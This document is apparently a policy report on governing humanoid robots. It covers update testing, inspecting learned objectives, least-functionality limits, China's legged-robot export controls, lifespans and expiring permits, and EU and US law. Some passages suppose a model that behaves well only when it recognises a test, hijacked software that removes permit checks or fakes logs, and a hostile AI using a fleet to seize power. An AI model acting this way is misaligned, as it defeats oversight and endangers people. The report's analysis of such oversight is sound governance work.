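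These results are weak evidence of how often real robots break rules. The programs were simplified stand-ins tested without a physical robot, and the best one had a version checker built for exactly the kind of change the test introduced. The paper also gives two different figures, 40% and 88%, for how often the code-writing program detected worsening conditions, so small differences deserve little weight. The experiment does show that a robot can keep working perfectly after an upgrade while breaking rules it has no way to check.

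A checking layer is attractive because it can block a forbidden action regardless of why the model chose it. However, it can only block actions that it recognises. In the simulation, opening a cabinet was a named action, so the layer could block it. A vision-language-action model produces a stream of joint movements, and somebody would have to build a system that recognises when those movements amount to opening a cabinet. The layer also has to remain in place after an update. Qin and colleagues upgraded the robot's skills, but a maker, or an attacker who controls the update channel, could replace the checking layer as well.

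### How far anyone can read a learned objective

The program that chose feasible actions did not take permission into account, yet it looked fairly obedient in testing. On the scenarios with restricted actions, fewer than 5% of its actions were unauthorised, against 34% for the program that considered only finishing the task. This was because it gave high scores to actions it had learned and low scores to unfamiliar ones, and the restricted actions were often unfamiliar. An update that taught it those actions would probably have removed most of its good behaviour.

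The same problem arises when a robot fails. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the possible causes of Astra's failures, even though the mistakes were simple and the model had no apparent reason to hide anything. If a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, for instance because the room contained no people, more tests in the same room would make it look safer without giving any more information about whether it was.

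An inspector could instead examine the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. The inspector can compare files to confirm that a robot runs the version its maker submitted for approval. This is useful for a fleet, since the same approved file can run on thousands of robots. But the file contains no list of aims, such as a number labelled "avoid people".

Interpretability research tries to determine what these numbers do, often by looking for patterns of activity inside a model that occur with particular concepts. Finding such a pattern does not by itself reveal the model's objective. If researchers find one that becomes active whenever a person is in view, they have learned that the model detects people, which it would need to do to avoid them, help them or chase them. They could then strengthen or suppress the pattern and watch how the robot moves, which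 gives better evidence than watching alone. But they would still be testing only some situations, and could miss a response that depends on a rare combination of circumstances.

A robot may also have no single objective to find. A movement model that keeps no record of the past may have only a large collection of habits, such as gripping cups by the handle. For such a model, it is more useful to find out which circumstances change those habits. The term "objective" better suits a planning model that breaks an hour's work into steps. For robots under delegated control, that model may run in a data centre, so an inspector who examined only the robot would miss it. The inspector's conclusions would also apply to only one version of the software, so a maker that sends an update every month would need a new inspection every month.

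Other kinds of evidence are easier to read and are useful for different things. The maker's documents show what it promised, which matters for deciding who is responsible, but the maker wrote them before it knew who would buy the robot. A robot's body limits what it can do, at least until somebody modifies it, but you can't tell from the body which of two uses a robot is meant for if both need the same strength and reach.

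Activity logs are the best evidence of how the operator uses a robot and what task it has been assigned. A log could show that the security firm's robot walks corridors at night, or that a warehouse robot made an extra trip to a storeroom. To explain the trip, the log would also have to record who gave the instruction and which rule allowed it. Three of the four programs that Qin and colleagues tested scored zero for keeping such records in the restricted-action scenarios. An attacker who controls the robot's software might also be able to falsify the logs, unless the robot sends copies somewhere the attacker can't reach.

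A thorough inspector could therefore know what a robot is for, what it is doing and roughly what it can do, and still have to guess its learned objective. The guess can be good for ordinary conditions, where there is plenty of behaviour to observe. It is least reliable for rare conditions and deliberate deception, which matter most if an AI system might use a fleet to seize power.

### Least functionality

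A government could restrict a robot's physical capabilities if nobody can be sure how its software will behave. Vermeer and colleagues propose that makers include only the hardware and software a robot needs for its planned use. They take the idea from least functionality, a cybersecurity principle that limits a system's functions so that it can do less harm if hijacked. The maker would start with the fewest capabilities that do the job, and regulators would ask it to justify any additions.

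For example, a robot that doesn't handle objects would have no hands. A robot that carries laundry would have motors only as fast and strong as laundry requires, and no spare sensors. Its computer would be just powerful enough for its task, making it less useful to an attacker who wanted to run a large AI model on it. The RAND team also suggests limiting the grip strength and range of motion of robots that care for old people, so that the robots can't pinch someone they are lifting.

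RAND's argument is about limiting harm after a hijacking, but the same restrictions would also make a robot's purpose easier to know, because they would bring its capabilities closer to that purpose. A machine with a flat top, four wheels and no arms is almost certainly for carrying things, even if it is found in a kitchen.

Limiting a robot's body to a narrow task offers only partial protection. In RAND's port scenario, the attack might begin with robots and vehicles that deliver explosives to fuel tanks. Such machines are built to carry things, and the harm comes from what they carry and where they take it. A narrow body also doesn't reveal the robot's learned objective, although it leaves a bad objective with fewer ways to cause harm.

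The economic objection is more serious. Most of the capabilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, as Vermeer and colleagues themselves acknowledge. They describe humanoids as the epitome of a general system, and generality is the reason to buy one. Suppose a shop could buy one humanoid for $30,000 to unload vans in the morning, stack shelves in the afternoon and clean floors at night. Three specialised machines at $15,000 each would cost $45,000, and each would stand idle for two-thirds of the day. The maker would also have to design three products and sell fewer of each. If a regulator asked why a robot that unloads vans needs five-fingered hands, the answer would be that the owner may want it to do something else next year.

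Makers could avoid much of this cost by building one capable body and locking some of its abilities in software. A warehouse version and a care version would then differ only in their settings. This would satisfy a buyer who wanted a slow, gentle robot. But whoever controls the updates can remove the lock, so it gives little protection against hijacking and is a less reliable limit than a weaker motor.

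Restrictions would also be hard to enforce. Vermeer and colleagues expect some makers to design robots that meet the letter of a restriction but avoid its intent, and they expect large numbers of robots to be hard to inspect. They conclude that few, if any, broad restrictions would avoid an economic cost, and prefer rules that depend on the setting. Under such rules, an ordinary vacuuming robot would be allowed in a home or an office, might face extra restrictions on a military base, and would be banned from a military command centre. The case for least functionality is strongest in places like the command centre, where a mistake about a robot's purpose would do more harm than the robot's labour is worth, and weakest in homes, where makers hope to sell the most general machines.

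### China's export controls

China has begun to sort some robots by their physical abilities. On 30 November 2026, its commerce ministry and customs administration announced that exporters of certain legged robots will need a licence from 29 December. The notice, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026), sets separate limits for robots that walk on feet and robots with wheels on their legs.

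| Property | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheeled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | At least 80 kg with batteries, or 65 kg without | Same |
| Stable operation | At 55 °C or above, or −30 °C or below | Same |
| Communication | By radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
| Range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Length of jump | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
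| Height it can climb | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

A robot needs a licence if it meets any of the seven conditions. A small, slow robot dog that can climb a 30 cm step therefore needs one, even if it falls below every other limit.

The notice covers a joint designed for a controlled robot only if its torque, or turning force, is both above 200 newton-metres and above 100 newton-metres per kilogram of the joint's mass. A torque of 200 newton-metres is roughly enough to hold a 20 kg weight at the end of a one-metre arm. A joint that produces 250 newton-metres would need a licence if it weighed 2 kg, but not if it weighed 4 kg, because it would then produce only 62.5 newton-metres per kilogram.

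Most humanoids with legs fall outside the hardware rules because the notice exempts robots with one or two legs, unless they can be joined together into a controlled robot. The Honor humanoid that won the Beijing half-marathon averaged about 25 km/h for 21 km, well beyond the limits for speed and range, but it has two legs. The notice gives no reason for the exemption. One possible reason is that other designs suit military use better. Juo-Min Chou, a Taiwanese defence researcher quoted in the Reuters review, thinks robots with four legs, tracks or wheels would generally be cheaper and easier to use in large numbers for simple reconnaissance and supply missions.

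The rules on software and technology are broader, covering every type of legged robot, including humanoids. They apply to specially designed operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to the cloud, and systems for collecting data and training models. They also cover know-how about dexterous hands, decision-making and groups of robots working together. A humanoid's body may therefore be exported from China without a licence even if some of the software written for it needs one.

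The ministry says it is controlling the robots as dual-use items that can serve military purposes such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026). It may have chosen physical limits because it can't see how foreign buyers will use the robots, though it does not say so. A customs officer can weigh a robot dog or measure how far it jumps, but can't tell from the dog whether it will inspect a factory or scout for an army. The ministry uses the limits to decide which exports to review, and then has to judge each application.

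In July 2026, the United States restricted imports of advanced robots. CAICT's *United States* (2026) explains that the American rule also describes robots partly by what they can do, such as moving and navigating on land. Unlike the Chinese hardware rule, it names humanoids and requires a robot to meet all of its conditions rather than just one. It applies only to foreign-made robots.

Physical limits give makers a reason to stay just below them. The Chinese notice accounts for this. Stan (2026), in *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December*, explains that exporters must declare robots that come close to the limits and list their specifications, and that customs can hold a shipment if it doubts the declaration. These checks work better for mass than for speed, because a maker could ship a robot dog whose software holds it to 19 km/h, then raise the limit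 by remote update once the dog is abroad. The rules on software might require a licence for that update, but customs officers can't stop a download at the border.

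## What sets a robot's lifespan

A humanoid robot can outlast its software support, its maker and the documents that described its purpose. Four clocks start when somebody buys one:

- The **service life** is that of the body.
- The **support period** is the time for which the maker supplies security and software updates.
- The **server life** is the time for which the maker runs the computers that the robot depends on. It usually ends if the company fails.
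- The **permitted period** is the time for which a law, licence or contract allows somebody to use the robot. A lease is an everyday example.

A robot can reach these limits years apart. For example, a hypothetical robot might have a battery rated for 1,000 full charge cycles and use four cycles a day.

| Time since purchase | What ends |
|---|---|
| 250 days | The first battery's rated life |
| 2 years | The maker's servers |
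| 3 years | The promised updates |
| 5 years | The body |

This robot lasts a buyer two years if it needs the servers to do its chores. If it works offline, it lasts closer to five years, but the buyer has to pay for seven replacement batteries.

A regulator would worry about the years in which the robot still works but nobody corrects its flaws. The promised three years of support leave two such years in a five-year life. If the updates came through the servers that closed, the third year of support could not be delivered, and there are three. At a steady yearly output, two-fifths to three-fifths of the robots in use would get no updates. If output doubled every year, only about a tenth of the robots would be more than three years old, so the problem would look small until growth slowed.

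Assessments of misuse risk should cover all five years, and perhaps more, because a thief or a hostile AI system may be willing to repair a robot that its owner would scrap. The robot still exists after its servers close, and it may then be easier to take over because nobody is sending it fixes or checking its logs.

### Batteries

Four charges a day is realistic for a robot that works long hours. Most humanoids run for two to four hours per charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, so four charges give 8 to 16 hours of work.

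Figures for how many charges a humanoid's battery can take are harder to find. Unitree's *G1 Battery and Charger User Manual* gives the capacity (421 watt-hours) and the charging time (about an hour and a half), but no cycle life. For comparison, Dazzle Robotics' *GenX Pro+ Solid-State Lithium-ion Battery Product Specification* (2024) rates a battery pack much smaller than a humanoid's at 600 cycles when drained over two hours and 500 when drained in 20 minutes. At a rate that would empty the pack in 12 minutes, the rating falls to 300 cycles, even though each of those cycles uses only 80% of the charge. At four cycles a day, the pack would reach these ratings in 150, 125 and 75 days. A humanoid that runs for two to four hours on a charge drains its battery, on average, no faster than the slowest of these rates, though lifting and sudden steps may briefly draw more power.

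A battery at the end of its rated life usually still works but holds less charge. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* explains that Agility's Digit keeps about an hour of running time in reserve in case something in its workspace forces it to pause. A warehouse might replace a battery that could no longer provide that reserve, but someone who wanted the robot for one short job could still use the battery.

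The definition of a cycle also matters. Atlas Copco's *Warranty*, for a battery not used in a humanoid, ends after 12 months or 500 charge cycles, and counts any charge that adds more than 10% as a cycle. A robot that took four full charges a day would use up the 500 cycles in 125 days. If it took the same energy in twenty top-ups of 20%, it would use them up in 25 days.

Replacing the battery restarts this part of the service life, if the right one is still on sale. Unitree's manual forbids G1 owners to use batteries from other suppliers. If Unitree stopped selling them, an owner who followed the manual could use the robot only until the last official battery wore out, though a thief would have no reason to follow it.

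### Gears, hands and faults

Joints wear out faster under heavy loads. SAIAS's *Testing and Evaluation of Mean Time Between Failures for Humanoid Robots* (2025), a draft standard from Shanghai's AI industry association, includes a formula for speeding up tests of the gears in a joint:

$$A = \frac{N_2}{N_1}\left(\frac{T_2}{T_1}\right)^{e}$$

$A$ is how many times faster the gear ages in the test than in normal use. $N_1$ and $T_1$ are its average speed and torque in normal use, and $N_2$ and $T_2$ are the same averages in the test. For a harmonic drive, a compact gear common in robot joints, $e$ is 3. Doubling the speed therefore doubles the wear, but doubling the torque multiplies it by eight. A gear that would last five years in light work would last about seven and a half months at twice the torque. A maker can't state a single service life for a general-purpose humanoid without assuming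 how its operator will use it.

A humanoid's hands may wear out first. GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025) quotes the XPENG chairman as saying that humanoids wore out rapidly when they tightened screws in factory tests, and that one hand costs as much as employing a worker for several years. ITES's *Dexterous Hands* (2026), an article from a trade fair, reports that Unitree, answering questions about its stock-market listing, named the hand's dexterity and durability as one of two barriers to mass use. The other was that AI models can't yet generalise well enough.

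Honda reports that its *Multi-Fingered Hand* completed 450,000 endurance cycles under various loads, including 24,000 in which it lifted 5 kg. At 100 grasps an hour, counting each grasp as one cycle, the whole test would represent 4,500 hours of work, with the 5 kg lifts making up only 240 of them. Honda doesn't say that the hand failed at the end of the test, so it could last longer.

For whole robots, the SAIAS draft sets a target mean time between failures (MTBF) of at least 1,000 hours. The draft calculates this as total operating time, including charging, divided by the number of faults. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, cites MTBF claims of 40,000 to 100,000 hours from makers of industrial robots. Those robots have been refined for decades, and most don't have to balance.

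A target of 1,000 hours doesn't mean that a robot lasts 1,000 hours. If it worked 16 hours a day for five years, it would run for 29,200 hours and need about 29 repairs. The draft's test also assumes that a robot's chance of failing in the next hour never changes. If the true MTBF is $\theta$, the chance of getting through $T$ hours of testing without a fault is

$$P = e^{-T/\theta}$$

For ordinary cases, the draft suggests testing at least two robots for a combined 1,610 hours and rejecting the model after one serious fault. A model with a true MTBF of 1,000 hours would pass about 20% of the time, and it would take a true MTBF of about 7,200 hours to pass 80% of the time. Passing is therefore fairly good evidence that a new robot meets the target, but little evidence about an old one, because two robots tested for five weeks each barely wear. The draft also excludes faults caused by parts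 used past their rated life, though it allows testers to use a different statistical model if wear becomes visible.

The five-year life in the illustration matches one figure from the industry. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, found a "five-year lifespan" for Digit v5 in the revenue assumptions that Agility filed with the US financial regulator. Agility plans to deploy about 800 of these robots in 2027, so none has yet worked for close to five years. The assumptions also include a price of $200,000 per robot and fees of $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, which total $180,000 over five years.

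In his debate with Cotra, Lee pointed out that a cut finger heals and that engineers don't know how to make anything that does this. He conceded that short-lived robots could be good enough if an AI needed very few of them, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. But Cotra and Lee both expect a self-sufficient AI to need far more robots.

### Support, servers and robots that lost their makers

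Firm promises of support for humanoids are hard to find. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) leaves the detailed warranty terms to a separate document. A warranty covers defects for a limited time and need not include security updates. Agility's financial forecast includes a yearly fee that covers software, but the forecast doesn't oblige the company to provide updates for five years.

A robot may also depend on remote servers, which a buyer can't tell by looking at it. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Corpuz and Bogle, 2026) explains that Agility's software for designing and managing its fleets' work runs in Amazon's cloud. A Digit robot that permanently lost this connection might still be able to walk but receive no instructions about which boxes to move. Customers who rent the robot for $8,500 a month could stop paying, while those who bought it would own a machine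 they could not easily use.

The maker of Jibo, a talking tabletop robot for families, sold its assets in 2018. In 2019 the robots played a message telling owners that the servers would soon close, which would leave the robots with only limited functions.

Embodied, the maker of a children's companion robot called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. Moxie relied on cloud services for conversation, so losing them would have left it of little use as a companion. The company then prepared an update that let owners with some technical skill connect the robot to a server they ran themselves. Embodied could do this only because it was still able to send updates.

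Aldebaran, the French maker of the humanoids NAO and Pepper, went into liquidation in 2025, and the Chinese company Maxvision bought its main assets. Much of what both robots did never needed Aldebaran's servers, because owners can program them over a local network. K-Scale Labs, an American start-up, closed later that year before most customers had received its K-Bot humanoid. The company had published its designs and software openly, so anyone with the parts and skill could continue the work, though nobody was obliged to.

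None of these robots could do much physical harm, but their makers' failures are informative because the power to update the robots went to different people in each case. Moxie's local server gave some of it to individual owners, which removed the single channel through which somebody could command or fix every robot. A company that buys another's assets may get the whole channel. An attacker would have to steal the keys that make a robot accept an update, while a buyer at a bankruptcy sale might get them legally and cheaply. A regulator worried about fleets should therefore care who buys a failed robot maker, even one with no money and few staff left.

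### When every part has been replaced

Repairs can make it unclear which robot a lifespan belongs to. Suppose a care home replaces its robot's battery every 250 days and, over six years, also replaces the hands, the joints, the computer and finally the frame, while updates replace all the software. Nothing from the original delivery is left. This resembles the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced.

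In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes imagined someone keeping the old planks from the ship of Theseus and building a second ship from them. A repair shop could do the same with a robot's worn joints and hands. The care home would say that it still has its robot, because the machine did the same job in the same building throughout, but the shop could say that it has the original, because it has all the parts the robot was built with.

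The four time limits on a robot's lifespan apply to different things, so identifying the relevant one doesn't require deciding which robot is the original. Wear affects individual parts, so a new elbow starts its own service life but doesn't extend that of a six-year-old shoulder. Support covers a combination of hardware and software that the maker has agreed to maintain. Server access is tied to an account or key, which the care home can keep through every repair. A permitted period applies to whatever the licence names, and a badly written licence could name the wrong thing.

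If a new part restarted the permitted period, an owner could extend it forever by replacing a finger every few years. If no repair restarted it, the care home might have to scrap a robot with nearly new parts because of the date on a frame that had since been replaced. A rule based on the robot's present condition and software would avoid both problems, though inspections would cost more. It would also have to cover the second robot, which may have no licence.

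A software update can replace a robot's whole learned model without changing the wear on its body. The buyer still has the same robot, but an inspector's findings apply to only one version of the software, so for inspection purposes it is nearly a new robot.

### Should robots expire unless someone renews them?

A government could require each robot to enforce its own permitted period. The robot would carry a permit with an expiry date, signed electronically to prevent forgery. It would check the date before starting a task, request a new permit before the old one expired, and park itself if none came.

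People have long discussed limits on robots' lives, mostly in fiction. O'Reilly's *Simply a Matter of Time*, a chapter from a book on androids, recalls the replicants of *Blade Runner*, whose designers gave them four years to live. The chapter describes a common fear in such stories, that androids would copy themselves and eventually take over people's resources. Limiting how long each body lasts would do little to prevent this, since a population that doubles every year keeps growing even if each robot lasts only four years. Robots could also leave the limit out of any robots they built.

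The public debate of 2017 was mostly about kill switches rather than lifespan. CNN's *Killing the immortal* mentioned the life span of robots in its headline, but it covered a proposal by European lawmakers to make kill switches mandatory. Tenzin Priyadarshi, the head of an ethics centre at MIT, worried that people might create something immortal without knowing the quality of its intelligence. The ethicist Patrick Lin called kill switches a "no-brainer" but said it was unclear whether governments or owners would control them. CNN also asked what should happen to a companion robot when its owner dies and nobody is left to care for it.

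The best argument for expiry is that the robot would stop even if everyone had forgotten it or it had no connection. A kill switch works only if somebody decides to use it and the signal reaches the robot. Expiry could also discourage theft. According to CNN, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the year after Apple added a kill switch, though other causes may have contributed.

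Some robots already stop running when abandoned, even without a permit that expires. According to the G1's manual, users should take the battery out to charge it, so an abandoned G1 runs down within hours unless a person or another robot recharges it. Permit expiry would matter more for robots that can charge themselves.

An expiring permit would be weaker protection against hijacking. An attacker who replaced the robot's software could remove the permit check, unless the maker had built it into separate hardware. A captured robot that behaved normally would keep getting new permits, since the issuer would have no reason to refuse. An assault that took minutes would be over long before any practical permit ran out.

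A longer permit can keep robots working through a failure at the issuer, but it also lets a stolen robot work for longer. If robots renew a 30-day permit only on its last day, a seven-day failure would stop about 23% of the fleet. If they renew every day, each always has at least 29 days left, so the failure would stop none of them. However, a stolen robot would keep working for about a month. In the earlier example, a hundred technicians could reach 14,000 robots in two weeks, so waiting for one-month permits to expire would take longer than sending people.

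Waste is a serious objection to expiring permits. If the issuer closed after two years, a $200,000 Digit whose body lasts five years would lose three-fifths of its working life, worth $120,000 if its value falls evenly. Owners could reasonably object that their purchase was more like a lease. They would also depend on the issuer's good behaviour. A maker could raise its renewal fee every year, and a government could refuse permits to a newspaper or an opposition party while renewing those of its own supporters. That would make expiry dangerous in the kind of power seizure that Davidson describes. Letting any of several issuers renew a permit would reduce this danger but make it easier for a thief to find one that would cooperate.

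Cutting a humanoid's power at its expiry date could be dangerous. If it were carrying a patient, both could fall. In a safer design, the robot would refuse new tasks after that date, finish its current one, put down its load and sit. It would also need a time limit for finishing, since hijacked software could keep reporting indefinitely that a task was in progress. Someone would still have to decide what the robot should do if that limit passed while it was carrying a person up a staircase.

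Expiry seems easiest to justify for leased robots in warehouses, because the maker still owns them, someone is on site to arrange a renewal, and the robots mostly handle boxes rather than people. Unless another organisation has agreed in advance to take over the permits, the case is much weaker in homes, where a robot may be helping someone out of bed and may outlast its maker.

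## What the law requires of mass-produced robots

An expiring permit would be a new legal duty for robot makers, who already have many. A maker can obey the law and still sell a dangerous robot, because the law can leave a hazard uncontrolled in three ways:

- **Missing rule:** no rule covers the hazard.
- **Missing standard:** a rule covers the hazard, but no technical standard sets out how to comply.
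- **Missing enforcement:** nobody enforces the rule.

These governance gaps need different remedies. Suppose home robots sometimes drop hot pans. If no law made anyone responsible for preventing this, a legislature would have to act. If a law required "safe handling" but nobody had agreed how to test a robot's grip, engineers would have to develop a test. If the test existed but no inspector ran it, the inspection agency would need money and staff.

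Four European Union laws matter most for humanoids.

| Law | Applies from | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Security flaws and updates |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for harm |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Physical safety |
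| AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Testing, logging and human oversight of AI |

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machines. It applies from 20 January 2027. Some guides give the date as 14 January, which lawmakers later corrected, as a table from IBF Solutions shows. The older Machinery Directive covers machines placed on the market up to 19 January, and the two laws do not overlap, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The date applies to each unit rather than each model, so two identical humanoids sold a week apart could fall under different laws.

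A maker has to assess a machine's risks, design the machine to reduce them, keep documents proving it has done so, and attach the CE mark that declares compliance. A maker can't avoid these duties by selling a robot's body without its software, because the definition of machinery includes a machine that lacks only the software for its intended application. However, the Regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for military or police purposes, so it doesn't cover purpose-built versions of the robots that would be most useful in a coup.

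Makers can assess most machines themselves, but six categories need an outside assessor. These include, according to a summary from the European Parliament, safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is unclear how many humanoids this covers, because a robot's model may stay fixed between updates while recordings from the owner's kitchen help to train the next version. If officials decide that a fixed model doesn't evolve, makers could assess many humanoids themselves. An industry statement, *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*, asked the EU to postpone outside assessment of AI until at least 24 months after officials finish interpreting the categories.

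Some of the requirements are hard to apply to a general-purpose robot. Perlo and colleagues quote one that forbids an autonomous machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". An inspector could easily check this for a robot that carries boxes along a marked route, but could hardly check it for one sold to help around the home. The Regulation also requires that people be able to correct a machine at all times. Perlo and colleagues ask whether that means steering it in real time, sending it a new model, or something else, and whether the user, the government or a private company should watch for problems.

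Standards would normally answer such questions. When a maker follows a harmonised standard, one formally recognised by the EU, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Officials and standards bodies have been reviewing about 670 older machinery standards for use under the new law. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (April 2026) record concerns that existing standards only partly cover AI and protection against hacking. The new standard on hacking, EN 50742, had a target publication date of October 2026, three months before makers must comply with the law.

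CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to delay the hacking requirements until the Cyber Resilience Act applies, so that makers would not have to redesign products twice. In April the Commission foresaw no delay. A missing standard doesn't excuse a maker, and Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises makers to assess risks against current technical standards in the meantime, and to take account of the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability.

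The older standards can also conflict with the new law. France told the April meeting that a planned revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on assessing machinery risks, would allow alternatives where physical guards are impractical, while the Regulation seems to require guards. A fence works well around a factory arm, but it would stop a humanoid from handing someone a cup.

Enforcement may be the weakest part of the law. The Commission told the same meeting that the authorities responsible for checking products on sale are under-resourced. Its contractor is studying machinery accidents, but the study focuses on accidents at work because national data are inconsistent and the EU's injury database was incompatible with it. If a home robot breaks someone's wrist, the injury may not appear in the figures officials use to decide which machines need stricter checks.

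### The AI Act and its postponement

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to the two dates in the table because standards and national authorities were not ready. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the regulation did not postpone the bans on certain practices or the duties for general-purpose AI models. A company that supplies a large general-purpose model to direct robots from a data centre therefore still has duties for the model.

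The same law removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. So for about 18 months, new humanoids will have to meet the general safety requirements for machines but not the AI Act's specific ones, such as those on the quality of training data.

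*AI omnibus* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomes the end of double assessment, which it estimates would have cost a typical small firm up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that workers can be killed when a machine's protective AI fails. Which side is right depends on rules the Commission has not yet written. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) also makes this point, noting that lawmakers say they are rearranging the duties rather than removing them.

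Lawmakers also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. The explanatory notes exclude AI that only provides convenience or automation, but the binding definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. For example, the small network that keeps a humanoid upright is designed for walking, not safety, but if it fails, a 30 kg robot could fall on a toddler. The definition seems to cover this network, although a maker could cite the notes to argue otherwise.

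A transitional rule favours mass production. For products still directly under the AI Act, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the duties begin can keep selling identical units without meeting those duties. The exemption lasts until the design changes significantly. A maker that sold one robot on 1 August 2028 could sell 100,000 identical ones the following year. Humanoids are updated more often than lifts, so the exemption is less useful for them, but it gives makers a reason to describe a new model as a minor change.

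### Updates and compensation

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to a network. From December 2027, makers must handle security flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, unless they expect people to use the product for less time. They must also tell buyers when support ends. Since September 2026, makers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw have had to report it within 24 hours.

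For a robot with a body that lasts five years, this would close the two-year gap left by a three-year promise of updates. A maker could still promise three years if it expected the robot to last only that long, but it would need to defend that estimate. The Act requires a maker that is closing down to warn users and authorities beforehand if it can no longer comply. If nobody takes over its robots, no rule requires anyone to keep providing security updates.

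The Product Liability Directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, lets injured people claim compensation from a maker without proving carelessness. They have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Software counts as a product. A maker can also be liable for a defect that arises after sale, if the cause is an update under the maker's control or the lack of a security update needed for safety.

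A family with a burnt kitchen would find it very hard to prove a defect in a neural network, so the Directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

### A cleaning robot that learns to cook

Suppose a Californian company sells a humanoid robot in Germany as a cleaner in March 2027. Two years later, an overnight update enables the robot to cook. The robot leaves a towel beside a gas flame, and the resulting fire injures a guest.

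It isn't certain which EU safety law applies to a humanoid sold for home use. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. If a humanoid counts as a household appliance, the radio law governs its safety, but the same robot sold to a hotel would be machinery. Since the 2026 changes, the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery but still applies directly to radio equipment, so the home version could in some cases be subject to stricter AI duties than the hotel version.

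If the robot is machinery, the update would require a new assessment if it was a "substantial modification". Baker McKenzie (2025) points out that the new law requires those who modify machines to assess risk. But a change is substantial only if the maker neither foresaw nor planned it. The change must also create a new hazard or increase a risk, in a way that requires either new protective devices and changes to the safety controls, or new measures for stability or strength.

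Cooking adds a fire hazard. The update may meet the rest of the definition if the robot needs a heat sensor that stops its arms, but it may not if the maker relies on training the robot to be careful. The maker could also argue that it planned the update, so the change was not a substantial modification. The AI Act's test is stricter because it is based on the original assessment.

The answers differ with who made the change:

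| Who added cooking | Who must reassess the robot | Who is probably liable for the fire |
|---|---|---|
| The maker, having assessed cooking before the sale | Nobody, unless the update differs from what the maker assessed | The maker, if the robot was defective |
| The maker, as a later idea | The maker, if the change is a substantial modification | The maker, if the update was defective |
| Another company, which then resells the robot | That company, if the change is substantial | That company for its change, and the maker for its own defects |
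| The owner, with a downloaded program | Probably nobody, for private use | Perhaps the program's developer, or the owner under ordinary negligence law |
| A hacker | Nobody | The maker, if poor security made the robot defective |

The guest could sue the importer if the maker is outside the EU. The maker can't reduce what it owes the guest just because a hacker also contributed to the fire. Liability therefore covers some updates that aren't reassessed. But the guest receives money only after the fire, while a reassessment might have led someone to add the heat sensor beforehand.

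A different new skill could bring the robot under medical-device rules. If the maker advertised that the robot could lift disabled people out of bed, it might count as a medical device.

### Safety standards for robots that can fall

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) lists the main industrial standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part for industrial robots and another for their installation. ISO/TS 15066, from 2016, covers robots that share a workspace with people. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers robots for homes and services. Perlo and colleagues cite a 2025 edition that emphasises reliable sensors and checking decisions with more than one kind of sensor.

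Legged humanoids don't fit these standards well. An emergency stop can cut the power to a factory arm while brakes hold it still, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby. ISO has been working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively on legs or wheels, but it was still a draft in 2025. It is meant for workplaces, so humanoids in homes would need a different standard.

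### The United States

American safety agencies mostly act after a robot is in use. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on rules about machine guards and cutting off power during repairs, and on employers' general duty to remove recognised serious hazards. For robots in homes, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of dangerous products, and companies must tell it about any defect that could create a substantial hazard. A company doesn't need approval from either agency to sell a humanoid or to send out a later update, such as the cleaning robot's cooking update.

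State law mainly governs compensation, and most states hold makers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. Courts have disagreed on whether software by itself is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. In 2023, Massachusetts lawmakers introduced a bill, supported by Boston Dynamics, to restrict weapons on robots.

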